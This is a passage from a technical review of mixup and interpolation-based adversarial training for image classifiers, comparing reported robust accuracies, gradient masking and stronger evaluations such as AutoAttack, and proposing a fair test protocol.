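| PGD and mixup | 93.55% | 45.11% | 96.53% | 41.60% |
| PGD and manifold mixup | 93.52% | 44.82% | 96.62% | 47.21% |

On CIFAR-10, blending seems to recover most of the accuracy lost in adversarial training without reducing robustness. On SVHN, ordinary mixup lowers accuracy under PGD by about five points.

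Lamb and colleagues suggest that blending helps because it makes the network discard irrelevant detail. To test this, they froze each network's internal features and trained a small network on top of them to reproduce random labels for 10,000 examples, which requires features detailed enough to tell individual examples apart. The small network got 92.08% of the labels right with features from ordinary training, 97.00% with features from PGD training and 71.00% with features from PGD training combined with manifold mixup.

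They also prove that, under certain conditions, the loss on blends of attacked images is approximately an upper bound on the loss on images given the same attack plus a small further change. Reducing the loss on the blends should therefore keep the other loss low. The theorem assumes that the network already classifies the attacked training images correctly, and it covers only training images, so it doesn't guarantee robustness on new ones.

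Later tests were much less favourable. In *Guided Interpolation for Adversarial Training*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) retrained networks with the method and tested them with AutoAttack. On a ResNet-18, the method was more accurate than standard adversarial training on unaltered images (90.61% against 81.72%) but less accurate under AutoAttack (36.43% against 47.25%). On a wide network, its accuracy was 50.85% under PGD but only 11.51% under AutoAttack, and the latter fell to 3.87% by the last epoch.

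Such a large gap between two attacks with the same budget suggests gradient masking, in which a model looks robust because its gradients are a poor guide for the attack. Lamb and colleagues had checked for this and found that adversarial examples made on other networks were weaker than direct attacks, and that PGD always succeeded with a large enough budget. However, they ran these checks on a smaller network, and a model can pass both and still fail against a stronger attack. The retest contradicts the claim that blending restores ordinary accuracy without reducing robustness.

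### Blend, then attack

The operations can also run in the opposite order:

1. Draw t and blend two unaltered images and their labels.
2. Attack the blend with PGD, staying within ε of it.
3. Train on the result with the blended label.

This attacks points between the classes, whereas the earlier method attacks only around real images. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) tested mixup and several other ways to stop robustness from declining late in training. None did better than early stopping, which uses the version of the network saved when it was most robust. Training with additional unlabelled data was a partial exception, but its results varied widely from epoch to epoch.

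*What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (2022) compared the two orders. Blending unaltered images gave more robustness than blending adversarial ones, but lower accuracy on unaltered images.

### Optimise the blend and the attack together

Bunk, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Optimized Mixup for Robust Classification*, make blending part of the attack:

1. Draw t, and start with a small random change to each image, δₐ and δ_b.
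2. Form the blend (1 − t)(a + δₐ) + t(b + δ_b) and measure how far the network's prediction is from the blended label.
3. Use the gradient to move δₐ, δ_b and t in the directions that increase this difference, keeping both changes within ε.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds, then train on the final blend.

Bunk and colleagues keep the guide's share below 35%, so the blend always stays closer to the other image. They compared all three orders on the same ResNet-18 network. The PGD columns refer to a 100-step attack. For AutoAttack, they used a shortened version and found little difference when they checked it against the full one. Their attack-then-blend version omits the loss on unaltered images that Lamb and colleagues include.

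| Training | CIFAR-10 unaltered | CIFAR-10 PGD | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 unaltered | CIFAR-100 PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack only | 83.3% | 49.8% | 47.3% | 56.7% | 24.9% |
| Attack, then blend | 82.5% | 49.7% | 46.6% | 55.7% | 27.2% |
| Blend, then attack | 78.5% | 51.9% | 47.1% | 50.3% | 28.5% |
| Together, t fixed | 80.5% | 52.2% | 48.2% | 53.8% | 29.2% |
| Together, t optimised | 79.8% | 54.0% | 48.7% | 52.0% | 29.1% |

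Joint optimisation was the most robust method on CIFAR-10. It beat training without any blending by 4.2 points under PGD but only 1.4 under AutoAttack, and its accuracy on unaltered images was 3.5 points lower. On a wide network, the gain under AutoAttack was smaller (52.64% against 51.99%).

With t fixed, letting the attack move both ends of the line gives it no larger a search region than starting from the finished blend, although Bunk and colleagues attribute the gain to a larger region. If neither end moves by more than ε in any feature, their weighted average doesn't either, and moving both ends by the same amount produces every change up to that size. For the toy pair with t = 0.25 and ε = 0.1, the blend is (0.35, 0.35, 0.35), and both methods can reach every point between 0.25 and 0.45 in each feature.

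Moving t is the only change that makes the search region larger. It added 1.8 points under PGD and 0.5 under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, but made no real difference on CIFAR-100. The rest of the advantage over blend-then-attack must come from how the search proceeds inside the same region, or from chance.

The attack moves both ends, so a blend can shift along the line between them and no longer match its label. Bunk and colleagues tried recalculating the label from the blend's final position, but this raised accuracy under AutoAttack by only 0.05 points. In a space with thousands of dimensions, an attack rarely pushes along the line between two particular images.

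Mixup may also depend on weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the network's parameters during training and uses the average for predictions. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) found that averaging raised robust accuracy by up to 5.79 points when training with mixup. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) reports a gain of 2.87 points from augmented data without outside images, and attributes it to the combination of augmentation and averaging. This dependence may explain why mixup looked useless in the 2020 tests.

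### Guided interpolation

Chen and colleagues object to mixup's random weights. Training on blends at every t, with labels in proportion, teaches the network to shift its prediction steadily from one class to the other. This linear behaviour helps ordinary accuracy by preventing erratic predictions between samples. But adversarial training needs the prediction to stay the same all around each sample, and labelling a blend that is still close to the cat sample as 90% cat and 10% dog teaches the network to change it.

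The argument is plausible, but linear behaviour doesn't by itself make a network less robust. Robust accuracy depends only on where the predicted class changes, and a prediction can switch from A to B at the midpoint whether it changes gradually or abruptly. The harm would have to come from lower confidence near the samples, which could let a smaller perturbation in some other direction change the class.

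They also worry that the training data become too easy. They call an image "attackable" if PGD can make the current network misclassify it. In their experiment, the share of attackable images dropped sharply after epoch 30, when the learning rate fell, and robust accuracy on the test set began to decline at about the same time. The shortage of attackable images may not have caused the decline, since both would also occur if the network were memorising its training data.

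The guided interpolation framework (GIF) uses information from the previous epoch to choose what to blend:

1. During each epoch, attack the original images and record which attacks succeed.
2. In the next epoch, draw random pairs from the recorded images and blend each pair half and half, along with the labels.
3. Fill each batch with 64 original images and 64 blends, attack them all, and train on the results.

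This is blend-then-attack with selected pairs and t fixed at 0.5. About 90% of the blends were attackable, a much higher share than with random mixup. "Attackable" has a stricter meaning here, because a blend counts only if the attack makes the network predict a class that *neither* parent belongs to. In a two-class problem, a blend of both classes could never count, so the measure would be useless for the toy classifier.

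The table shows the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, both at the most robust point of training and at the end.

| Training | Unaltered, best | PGD, best | AutoAttack, best | PGD, end | AutoAttack, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | 81.72% | 51.05% | 47.25% | 45.47% | 43.28% |
| GIF | 81.59% | 53.57% | 47.91% | 52.06% | 45.59% |

At its best checkpoint, the GIF network gains 2.5 points over the baseline under PGD but only 0.7 under AutoAttack. Its benefit is larger at the end of training, when it has lost less robustness than the baseline. Early stopping would give most of this benefit.

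The ablations, which vary one part of the method at a time, mostly support the design. Chen and colleagues trained with several fixed weights:

| Weight t | Unaltered | PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84.42% | 47.88% | 46.85% |
| 0.2 | 84.10% | 49.72% | 48.30% |
| 0.3 | 83.73% | 52.27% | 48.88% |
| 0.4 | 83.46% | 52.81% | 49.08% |
| 0.5 | 81.59% | 53.57% | 50.07% |

CW here is a version of PGD that maximises the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score. Weights of 0.1 and 0.2 gave less robustness than standard adversarial training. Drawing t from either a uniform or a beta distribution did worse than fixing it at 0.5.

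*Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* found that mixup works best with small values of α, which put most weights close to 0 or 1. Most of the blends are therefore almost unmixed images with almost one-hot labels. This is compatible with GIF's results, because GIF's batches consist of unmixed images and even blends. Both results are evidence against using weights between these two cases, which give a soft label to an image that still clearly belongs to one class.

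The share of blends made less difference. Equal numbers of originals and blends gave 53.57% accuracy under PGD, twice as many blends gave 53.05%, and half as many gave 51.98%. Waiting until epoch 30 to introduce the blends raised accuracy under CW from 49.13% to 50.07% and left accuracy under PGD unchanged, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 0.8 points. The early epochs already have plenty of attackable images, so waiting also saves the work of blending.

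Chen and colleagues also added GIF to other forms of adversarial training. With TRADES, which penalises any difference between the predictions for an image and its attacked copy, GIF raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 52.54% to 53.37% on a wide network. With FastAT, which trains on single-step attacks, GIF lowered the best AutoAttack accuracy from 43.70% to 41.91% on a wide network but raised it by nearly two points on a ResNet-18.

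### Blending towards an adversarial vertex

In *Adversarial Vertex Mixup*, Lee, Lee and Yoon (2020) interpolate from a single source image, without a second image. They attack the source a to find an adversarial change δ, then extend that change by a factor γ to reach a point they call the adversarial vertex, a + γδ. They train on random points on the line from the source to the vertex, with labels that become softer toward the vertex.

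For CIFAR-10, γ is 2, so the vertex lies at twice the perturbation budget. The label at the source is 100% the correct class, while the label at the vertex is split equally among all ten classes, at 10% each. The adversarial example lies halfway between the source and the vertex, so its label is 55% the correct class and 5% each of the other nine.

In the toy classifier with a budget of 0.1, the adversarial example is (0.3, 0.3, 0.2) and the vertex is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), which has a score of −0.2. With two classes, an equivalent label would be half A and half B, which would put the tie between the classes 0.2 from the source whether or not any sample of B is nearby. A guide sample gives some evidence of where the other class begins, but the vertex depends only on the chosen budget. Even the closest CIFAR-10 images from different classes are more than three times as far apart as a source and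 its vertex, so a person would nearly always give the vertex the source's label.

Soft labels are meant to stop adversarial training before it entirely discards weak but useful features. Lee and colleagues argue that adversarial training relies too heavily on features that look reliable only because the training set is small. Their model has one strong feature and several weak ones, some of which look strong in the training data by chance. Adversarial training reduces the weights of the other weak features to zero. With ten weak features, two of which look strong, the best weight for each of the other eight is 0.08 when all the weights add up to 1.

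On CIFAR-10, the method reached 93.24% accuracy on unaltered images and 58.23% under 20-step PGD, compared with 86.88% and 46.34% for standard adversarial training. Its advantage was 11.9 points under PGD but only 6.3 under CW. Label smoothing without blending gave 3.3 of those 6.3 points, so the vertex contributes about half.

Lee and colleagues warn that the method may not withstand attacks unlike the one used in training. They then combined it with feature scattering, which makes more varied adversarial examples, and reported 82.31% accuracy under PGD. This is higher than any of Bunzel's 98 models scored under AutoAttack. Changing only the label settings moved the accuracy between 53.42% and 82.31%. On CIFAR-100, the combined method was slightly more accurate under FGSM than on unaltered images. Lee and colleagues did not test either version with AutoAttack, and these results are too odd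 to accept without that test.

### Moving features away from the nearest other class

Interpolation moves a sample towards another class, whereas Singh and colleagues aim to push the classes apart during training, so that a small change is less likely to move an image from one to another. For each attacked image, they find the nearest sample of another class in the batch, measured by the network's outputs, and try to remove what the two have in common before computing the loss. They do the same for the unaltered image.

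Their formula doesn't do quite what they describe. For an output z and its neighbour z*, it gives

z − λ (z · z* / ‖z‖²) z,

which only makes z shorter. Removing the neighbour's direction would require subtracting a multiple of z*. Suppose z = (3, 1) and z* = (1, 2). With λ = 1, the printed formula gives (1.5, 0.5), which points the same way as before, whereas actual removal gives (2, −1), which has nothing in common with z*.

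The strength λ is also only 0.001 in the experiments, so in this example the formula shortens z by 0.05%. Such a small change seems unlikely to separate classes. In tests with λ from 0.0001 to 0.1, accuracy under PGD stayed between 54.14% and 54.82%.

The method builds on MART, a form of adversarial training that gives extra weight to misclassified images. Squeeze training, another competitor, considers the changes that lower the loss most as well as those that raise it most.

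| Training | CIFAR-10 unaltered | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 unaltered | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | 82.78% | 47.63% | 57.27% | 24.60% |
| MART | 80.70% | 47.49% | 55.03% | 25.13% |
| Squeeze training | 83.10% | 50.50% | 58.44% | 25.61% |
| Singh and colleagues | 81.26% | 49.14% | 55.43% | 26.31% |

It beats MART on both datasets but squeeze training only on CIFAR-100. Singh and colleagues took the competitors' figures from earlier publications, so differences in implementation may account for some of the gain. Their own CIFAR-100 accuracy under PGD is also suspicious because it is higher with 100 steps (32.34%) than with 20 (31.55%), although more steps should make the attack at least as strong.

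Using the nearest other class is still reasonable. When Singh and colleagues examined an MNIST network, the closest samples from other classes nearly always came from a single class, such as 8s around a 5. This also helps in choosing guides, because it shows which boundary a source is most likely to cross. *Gain from Neighbors* reports a similar pattern in errors on data that differ from the training set, and perturbs images towards the neighbouring classes.

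### Signs of trouble during training

A drop in accuracy on unaltered images is easy to measure, but some drop is normal in adversarial training. In fine-tuning, the original classifier's accuracy is the baseline. If the drop grows with the guide's share of the blends, or occurs mainly in the pairs of classes being blended, wrong labels are a likely cause. In that case, reducing the guide's share or softening the labels is a better remedy than more training.

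Accuracy on unaltered images can rise or hold steady while robustness falls, so robustness needs to be measured separately, on images kept out of training. In Chen and colleagues' standard adversarial training run, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 81.72% at the most robust point to 84.77% at the end, while accuracy under PGD fell by more than five percentage points.

Samples can also become too easy for the network. Bunk and colleagues note that adversarially trained networks can reach nearly 100% accuracy on attacked training images but less than 50% on attacked test images. A fixed fine-tuning set is especially easy to memorise. If the network soon classifies nearly all the generated samples as labelled, further epochs on them will teach it little. The next step is to generate new samples against the updated network. If it still fails on these, it has learned the particular samples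 rather than the region around them.

Overfitting to one kind of perturbation is harder to notice, because the model keeps performing well against the attack used in training. In an extreme case, a wide network trained with FastAT fell from a peak of 46.14% accuracy under 20-step PGD to 6.79% at the end of training, while its accuracy on unaltered images rose to 89.56%. Adding GIF didn't prevent the drop in accuracy under PGD.

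When Chen and colleagues generated GIF's training examples with CW instead of PGD, accuracy under PGD rose from 53.57% to 59.65%, but accuracy under CW fell from 50.07% to 47.79%. A gain under one attack and a drop under another is a reason for suspicion, though they call the result promising. Testing the network every few epochs with a second attack that uses a different loss function would reveal such a difference early, and choosing the final network by the lower of the two accuracies would avoid favoring one that improves under only one attack.

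## Testing whether the trained model is more robust

Accuracy under any one attack is only an upper limit on the network's true robust accuracy, because the attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. High accuracy on fresh interpolated samples is even weaker evidence of robustness, because nobody has searched for the inputs most likely to fool the network.

Suppose an attack on the toy classifier has an L2 budget of 0.35. A straight-line blend within that distance of the source contains at most 34% of the guide. The boundary is at 40%, so the classifier assigns every such blend to A, and its accuracy on them is 100%. But moving the source by 0.35 along (4, 1, 0) raises its score by 1.44, more than the 1.2 needed to reach the boundary.

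Real networks trained on blends have the same weakness. *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* (Yang, Khanna and colleagues, 2020) tested a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with mixup alone. The network classified 96.0% of unaltered test images correctly, but only 2.0% under 20-step PGD at 8/255. Its accuracy was 46.3% against adversarial examples made on a different network, so testing with transferred examples alone would have greatly overstated its robustness.

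A direct attack can also give a misleading estimate of robustness. In *Imbalanced Gradients*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) trained wide residual networks with and without label smoothing and tested them with FGSM, PGD and margin decomposition, a stronger attack they developed.

| Training | FGSM | PGD | Margin decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.41% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary, smoothed labels | 48.09% | 10.86% | 0.00% |
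| Adversarial | 56.88% | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| Adversarial, smoothed labels | 59.10% | 51.15% | 44.54% |

Label smoothing seems to make the ordinary network more robust under both standard attacks, but the stronger attack fools the smoothed network on every image. In adversarial training, label smoothing raises accuracy by nearly six points under PGD but not at all under the stronger attack. Many methods that train on interpolated samples also soften the labels, so a gain under PGD alone is poor evidence that they make a model more robust.

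### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when misleading gradients make a model look robust. This can happen when the model contains steps that have no useful derivative, when random components change the gradient from one run to the next, or when gradients vanish or explode.

Vanishing gradients can result from nothing more than the scale of the scores. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, start from the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for an input x of class y,

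∇L = (p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ p_i ∇z_i, summed over the other classes i,

where z are the scores and p the probabilities. If p_y is almost 1, every factor in front of a gradient is almost 0. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant has this effect without changing a single prediction.

For example, multiplying the toy classifier's scores by 100 gives the source a score of −120 and class B a probability of about 10⁻⁵². In 32-bit arithmetic, that probability rounds to zero, so PGD starting at the source has no direction to follow, even though the boundary is only 0.24 away in L-infinity distance.

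Croce and Hein found this fault in a published CIFAR-10 network that classified 81.30% of unaltered images correctly. An improved version of PGD with the cross-entropy loss left the network's accuracy at 79.67%, while AutoAttack cut it to 40.22%. Dividing the network's scores by a constant made PGD's estimate much more accurate.

They also propose a loss that ignores scale, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

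DLR = −(z_y − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

If the correct class scores 5 and the next two score 3 and 1, the loss is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying the scores by 100 gives −200/400, which is also −0.5.

### AutoAttack and Adaptive Auto Attack

AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings, so that nobody has to tune them for each new defence:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss takes 100 steps. The step size starts at twice the budget. At set checkpoints, the attack halves the step if too few recent steps have raised the loss, and returns to the best point so far.
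- Auto-PGD with a targeted form of the DLR loss aims at nine wrong classes in turn, with 100 steps for each.
- A targeted version of FAB, the attack that looks for the shortest change to the boundary, also tries nine classes.
- Square Attack changes the image at random and keeps changes that help. It uses up to 5,000 queries and sees only the scores, never the gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Combining them matters because they can succeed on different images. On one CIFAR-10 defence, FAB left the accuracy at 79.28%, the same as on unaltered images. Targeted Auto-PGD cut it to 32.34%, Square Attack to 20.44%, and all four together to 18.50%.

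Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. All but one had a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported, and the difference was more than ten points for 13 models. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and don't claim that it finds every adversarial example.

In *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) aimed to get the same result with less computation. Their method builds on output diversified initialisation (ODI), which gives each class score a random weight between −1 and 1, changes the image to raise the weighted sum, and starts PGD from there. Adaptive Auto Attack also records which weights led to successful attacks and favours weights with the same signs in later restarts. It stops attacking images whose loss remains low and uses the saved steps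 on the others.

Across nearly 50 models, Adaptive Auto Attack always lowered accuracy slightly more than AutoAttack did, by 0.1 points on average, and used about a tenth of the forward passes. "Adaptive" here means that the attack adjusts automatically to the model's outputs, whereas an "adaptive attack" usually means one that a person designs after studying how a particular defence works.

### Adversarial Interpolation Training under stronger attacks

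Zhang and Xu proposed Adversarial Interpolation Training in 2020. It alters an image so that its features move towards those of another image, and adjusts the label. Pixel changes stay within 8/255, so the result is not a visible blend of the two pictures. Interpolated Adversarial Training, despite the similar name, attacks images first and then blends them. *PyTorch Code for "Adversarial Interpolation Training"* includes a trained CIFAR-10 model, so others can test it independently.

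A related method, feature scattering, comes from Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*. It alters a whole batch of images together:

1. Compute the features of the original images and of slightly perturbed copies.
2. Measure the distance between the two sets of features as the lowest total cost of matching one set to the other. The cost of matching two images is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their features.
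3. Change the copies to increase this distance, keeping each one within the budget.
4. Train on the copies with the labels of the originals.

The third step doesn't use the labels because Zhang and Wang wanted to avoid "label leaking", where the perturbation reveals the correct class and the network learns to recognize the perturbation instead of the picture. They also argue that perturbations aimed only at the current boundary neglect other useful directions.

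Liu and colleagues retested models from both methods. The table compares them with a model adversarially trained with TRADES.

| Test on CIFAR-10 | Adversarial interpolation | Feature scattering | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 90.25% | 89.98% | 84.92% |
| Robust accuracy as first reported | 68.70% | 60.60% | 56.43% |
| PGD | 66.72% | 54.63% | 54.02% |
| ODI | 49.35% | 42.91% | 53.31% |
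| AutoAttack | 36.45% | 36.62% | 53.08% |
| Adaptive Auto Attack | 36.21% | 36.31% | 53.01% |

Adversarial interpolation goes from 12 points ahead of TRADES to nearly 17 points behind. It also does worse than the early adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which kept 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack in Croce and Hein's tests, though it is about three points more accurate than that network on unaltered images.

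Croce and Hein's results for the separate attacks show where the drop comes from. They ran the untargeted DLR attack for comparison, although it is not part of AutoAttack.

| Attack | Adversarial interpolation | Feature scattering | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 71.40% | 64.42% | 55.28% |
| Square Attack | 66.88% | 59.12% | 59.43% |
| Auto-PGD, DLR, untargeted | 49.40% | 48.96% | 54.04% |
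| FAB, targeted | 38.99% | 38.48% | 53.45% |
| Auto-PGD, DLR, targeted | 37.54% | 37.29% | 53.10% |

Changing the attack's loss lowers the adversarial interpolation model's accuracy by 22 points, and targeting each wrong class in turn lowers it by another 12. For TRADES, the two changes together make a difference of about two points.

Square Attack normally does worse than a gradient attack because it has less information, and it does worse against TRADES. Against the other two models, it does better than Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, which suggests that their gradients are misleading. This makes Square Attack a useful check, but a researcher who added only this attack would still have put the robust accuracy of adversarial interpolation at about 67%.

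### What could explain the gap

Ma and colleagues attribute such gaps to "imbalanced gradients", a form of gradient masking that the usual checks miss. Many attacks maximise the margin, which is the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score. They can do this by raising the first score or lowering the second. If the two call for opposite changes to a pixel, the attack follows the larger gradient, even if that doesn't lead to an adversarial example.

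Suppose an input has one feature, x = 0, and the attacker may move it anywhere between −2 and 2. The margin, which is the wrong class's score minus the correct class's score, starts at −6. Moving right lowers the correct score by 3 per unit and the wrong score by 1 per unit, so the margin rises by 2 per unit. The attack follows this slope to x = 2, where the margin is −2 and the prediction is still correct. Moving left lowers the margin at first, but farther on the wrong score may rise steeply enough to overtake the correct one. An attack that used only the slope of the wrong score would have moved left.

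The margin decomposition attack uses this idea. For the first 20 of its 100 steps, it either raises the highest score among the wrong classes or lowers the correct class's score, alternating between restarts. It then maximises the full margin. The attack cut the adversarial interpolation model's accuracy to 45.07%, compared with 73.05% under PGD, and the feature scattering model's accuracy to 42.16%, compared with 69.35% under PGD.

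Ma and colleagues report higher accuracy under PGD than Liu and colleagues do, by nearly 15 points for feature scattering. Ma and colleagues used fixed steps of 0.8/255, while Liu and colleagues started with steps as large as the whole perturbation budget and gradually reduced them. Accuracy under PGD therefore means little for these models without the attack settings.

The attack's starting point also affects the measured accuracy. Liu and colleagues ran their attack with the signs of the learned weights reversed, so that it started in the directions that had worked least well. The accuracy of the adversarial interpolation model rose from 40.01% to 55.47%, while that of an ordinary adversarially trained model rose only from 53.33% to 53.59%. For some defences, the most effective start for the attack raised the score of the correct class, the opposite of what an attacker would normally try.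 Liu and colleagues suggest gradient masking as a possible reason.

The first reported robustness figures were certainly far too high. The adversarial interpolation model classifies 90.25% of test images correctly, but AutoAttack found adversarial examples within the budget for 53.80% of the test set. Each of these is an altered image that anyone can check.

The cause is less certain. Ma and colleagues showed experimentally that label smoothing can create a gap between PGD and a stronger attack, and both methods soften their labels. But smoothing produced a gap of 6.6 points in their own adversarially trained network, compared with 27 to 28 points for these two methods. They did not retrain either method without softened labels, so smoothing may explain only part of the difference. The way the methods make their training images may also contribute. Ma and colleagues think ordinary adversarial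 examples limit the imbalance because they push images towards specific wrong classes, and feature scattering perturbs images without using classes.

In *LAFEAT*, Yu, Gao and Xu offer another possible explanation. They trained a small classifier on the output of an internal layer, then altered images to raise that classifier's loss. Many of these images also fooled the complete network, including models from both methods. They speculate that PGD fails because it uses only the final output and does not exploit weaknesses in the internal layers. Both this explanation and the one based on imbalanced gradients could be true, since an attack on an internal layer also avoids a misleading gradient at the output.

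### A theoretical bound for mixup

There is a theoretical argument that mixup should help against small attacks. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, write the mixup loss as

mixup loss = ordinary loss + R₁ + R₂ + R₃ + remainder.

R₁ and R₂ depend on the slope of the network's output around each training sample, and R₃ depends on the output's curvature. These terms arise because mixup moves each training sample towards another, so the loss on the blend depends on how the output changes along the way. Minimising the mixup loss therefore influences the slope, which also determines how much a small adversarial perturbation can change the output.

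For a linear classifier with two classes and weights θ, Zhang, Deng and colleagues drop the remainder and prove that

mixup loss ≥ average adversarial loss,

where the attacker may move sample xᵢ by an L2 distance of εᵢ√d. Here d is the number of features and

εᵢ = m × c × |cos(θ, xᵢ)|.

The factor m is the average fraction of the distance to its partner that mixup moves a sample. It is 1/3 when all blending weights are equally likely (α = 1) and 1/7 when α = 0.2. The constant c sets the minimum length of each input, which is c√d. The cosine measures how closely the sample's direction matches that of the classifier's weights. The same bound covers L-infinity changes of up to εᵢ in every feature.

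The proof assumes that the classifier gets every training sample right. It also replaces the adversarial loss with a second-order approximation, which is reliable only for small changes. Zhang, Deng and colleagues extend the result to networks with common piecewise linear layers. In tests on a simple two-dimensional dataset, they found the approximation of the mixup loss accurate for a logistic regression and a two-layer network.

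The protected distance can be very small. For a CIFAR-10 image with c = 0.5 and α = 1, the cosine must be at least 0.19 for εᵢ to reach 8/255. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, which would protect only against changes of less than one colour step. Zhang, Deng and colleagues observed that the smallest cosine tended to rise during training, but the theorem doesn't guarantee any particular protected distance.

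An upper bound is also useful only if it is low, and the mixup loss cannot fall to zero, because a network must assign probability to both classes to fit a mixed label. With two equally common classes and α = 1, the lowest possible average loss is 0.25. A misclassified sample has a loss of at least 0.69, so even if the approximations were exact, the bound would allow an attacker to succeed on up to 36% of the training samples.

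Mixup's experimental failures are compatible with this theory. Bunk and colleagues say that neither mixup nor manifold mixup resists multi-step attacks. Even when Yang, Khanna and colleagues halved the budget to 4/255, their mixup network kept only 6.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on CIFAR-100. Zhang, Deng and colleagues limit their claim to small attacks, which tend to be single-step, and leave stronger attacks to future work. Their theorem explains why mixup helps somewhat against FGSM but does not justify using it as a defence.

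### Boundary thickness

Distance to the boundary does not describe how quickly the network's prediction changes around it. Yang, Khanna and colleagues propose a measure of this, boundary thickness:

thickness = average over pairs (x_r, x_s) of [ ‖x_r − x_s‖ × ∫₀¹ 1{c₁ < g(x(t)) < c₂} dt ].

Inputs x_r and x_s have different predicted classes, i and j. The point x(t) = (1 − t)x_r + t·x_s moves along the line between them, and g is the probability of class i minus that of class j. The indicator 1{…} equals 1 where g lies between c₁ and c₂, and 0 elsewhere. The formula therefore gives the average length of the part of the line where the network's uncertainty between the two classes is within the range set by c₁ and c₂.

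With limits of 0 and 0.5, the stretch in the toy classifier runs from the boundary to the points where A has a probability of 75%, and the score changes by 1.10 over it. The stretch is 0.27 long in the direction (4, 1, 0) and 0.38 long on the line from source to guide, so the thickness depends on which pairs of points the researcher chooses.

Yang, Khanna and colleagues started from a random training image and used PGD to move it towards a randomly chosen wrong class. They then measured along the line between the image and its adversarial example, rather than along a line between real images of different classes. They used limits of 0 and 0.75 and averaged over 320 images.

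On CIFAR-10, networks trained with mixup had the thickest boundaries, followed by those trained ordinarily and then those trained without weight decay. Accuracy on images with noise, blur and other common corruptions followed the same order. Among adversarially trained networks, those with thicker boundaries tended to have higher robust accuracy on test images and a smaller gap between training and test. Average distance to the boundary distinguished these networks much less well.

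They also prove that minimising the mixup loss gives the best possible worst-case thickness. Yet a thick boundary is not enough for robustness, since the mixup network had 2.0% accuracy under PGD. Thickness can also change while robustness stays the same. Halving every score in the toy classifier doubles the distance between the two limits from 0.27 to 0.53, but leaves all predictions and adversarial examples unchanged.

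Yang, Khanna and colleagues used their thickness measure to design noisy mixup, which sometimes replaces a training image with random noise, labelled as a reject class "NONE", and blends it with real images. Accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images rose from 78.5% to 83.6%, and accuracy under PGD rose from 2.0% to 11.7%. Accuracy was 78.0% against examples made on another network, so the transferred attack again made the model look much more robust than it was. Thickness can help compare similar networks or explain a result, but it can't replace testing the model with an attack.

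### Interpolation on the benchmarks

In Liu and colleagues' table of 35 CIFAR-10 models, feature scattering ranks 32nd and adversarial interpolation 33rd. The leading model in 2022 used additional unlabelled images and kept 65.88% accuracy under AutoAttack. The most robust models in Ma and colleagues' tests ranked highest because they used extra unlabelled data, a better network architecture, or perturbations of the network's weights during training. None of these techniques moves a sample towards another class.

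Robustness has improved considerably since then. The best model in Bunzel's comparison, at 75.28%, has about twice the robust accuracy of adversarial interpolation.

Interpolation may still help. The second-place model in the 2022 table, at 64.25%, came from *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, which studied mixup among other ways to enlarge the training set. But models on a leaderboard also differ in data, network size and training time, so only a controlled comparison can show whether interpolation contributed anything.

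### A test protocol

A fair test of an interpolation method needs several networks that differ only in their training samples:

1. Choose the architecture, the perturbation budget and the labelling rule in advance. Use separate validation images to select settings and the best epoch, and save the test set for the final measurement.
2. Train one network with the proposed samples and another with standard adversarial training.
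3. Train a third in which each sample moves in a random direction instead of towards a guide.
4. Train a fourth on straight-line blends of the same pairs, with one weight for all features.
5. Give every network the same amount of computation. Count all forward and backward passes, including those spent on finding guides, searching for weights or training an image generator.
6. Measure accuracy on unaltered images and under AutoAttack, then run an adaptive attack designed for the method.
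7. Repeat the whole procedure with at least five random seeds and publish the mean and spread.

The random-direction network tests whether the guides add anything beyond noise. Its training samples should have the same labels as the guided ones and be equally far from their source images. This baseline is fairly easy to beat, because a random change to an image hardly moves it towards the boundary.

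The one-weight baseline, a straight-line blend, is harder to match fairly. If both blends have the same length, the straight-line blend may stop short of the boundary. If both reach the boundary, the straight-line blend usually changes the source more. Running both comparisons shows how much of the benefit comes from reaching the boundary and how much comes from reaching it with a smaller change.

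The adaptive attack depends on the design of the defence. For a network trained on soft labels, the attacker should try raising each wrong class's score separately as well as maximising the full margin. If there is a reject class, the attacker should look for inputs that the network assigns to a wrong real class, and the results should list rejections separately from correct answers. If the method works on latent representations, the attack should also target the internal layers.

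Accuracy should fall to nearly zero as the perturbation budget becomes very large, PGD should do at least as much damage as FGSM, and a gradient attack should normally beat Square Attack. If any of these doesn't hold, the attack needs a closer look before the defence gets credit. Adaptive Auto Attack is practical for checking intermediate versions, since it needed 3.63 million forward passes for the TRADES model, compared with 42 million for AutoAttack.

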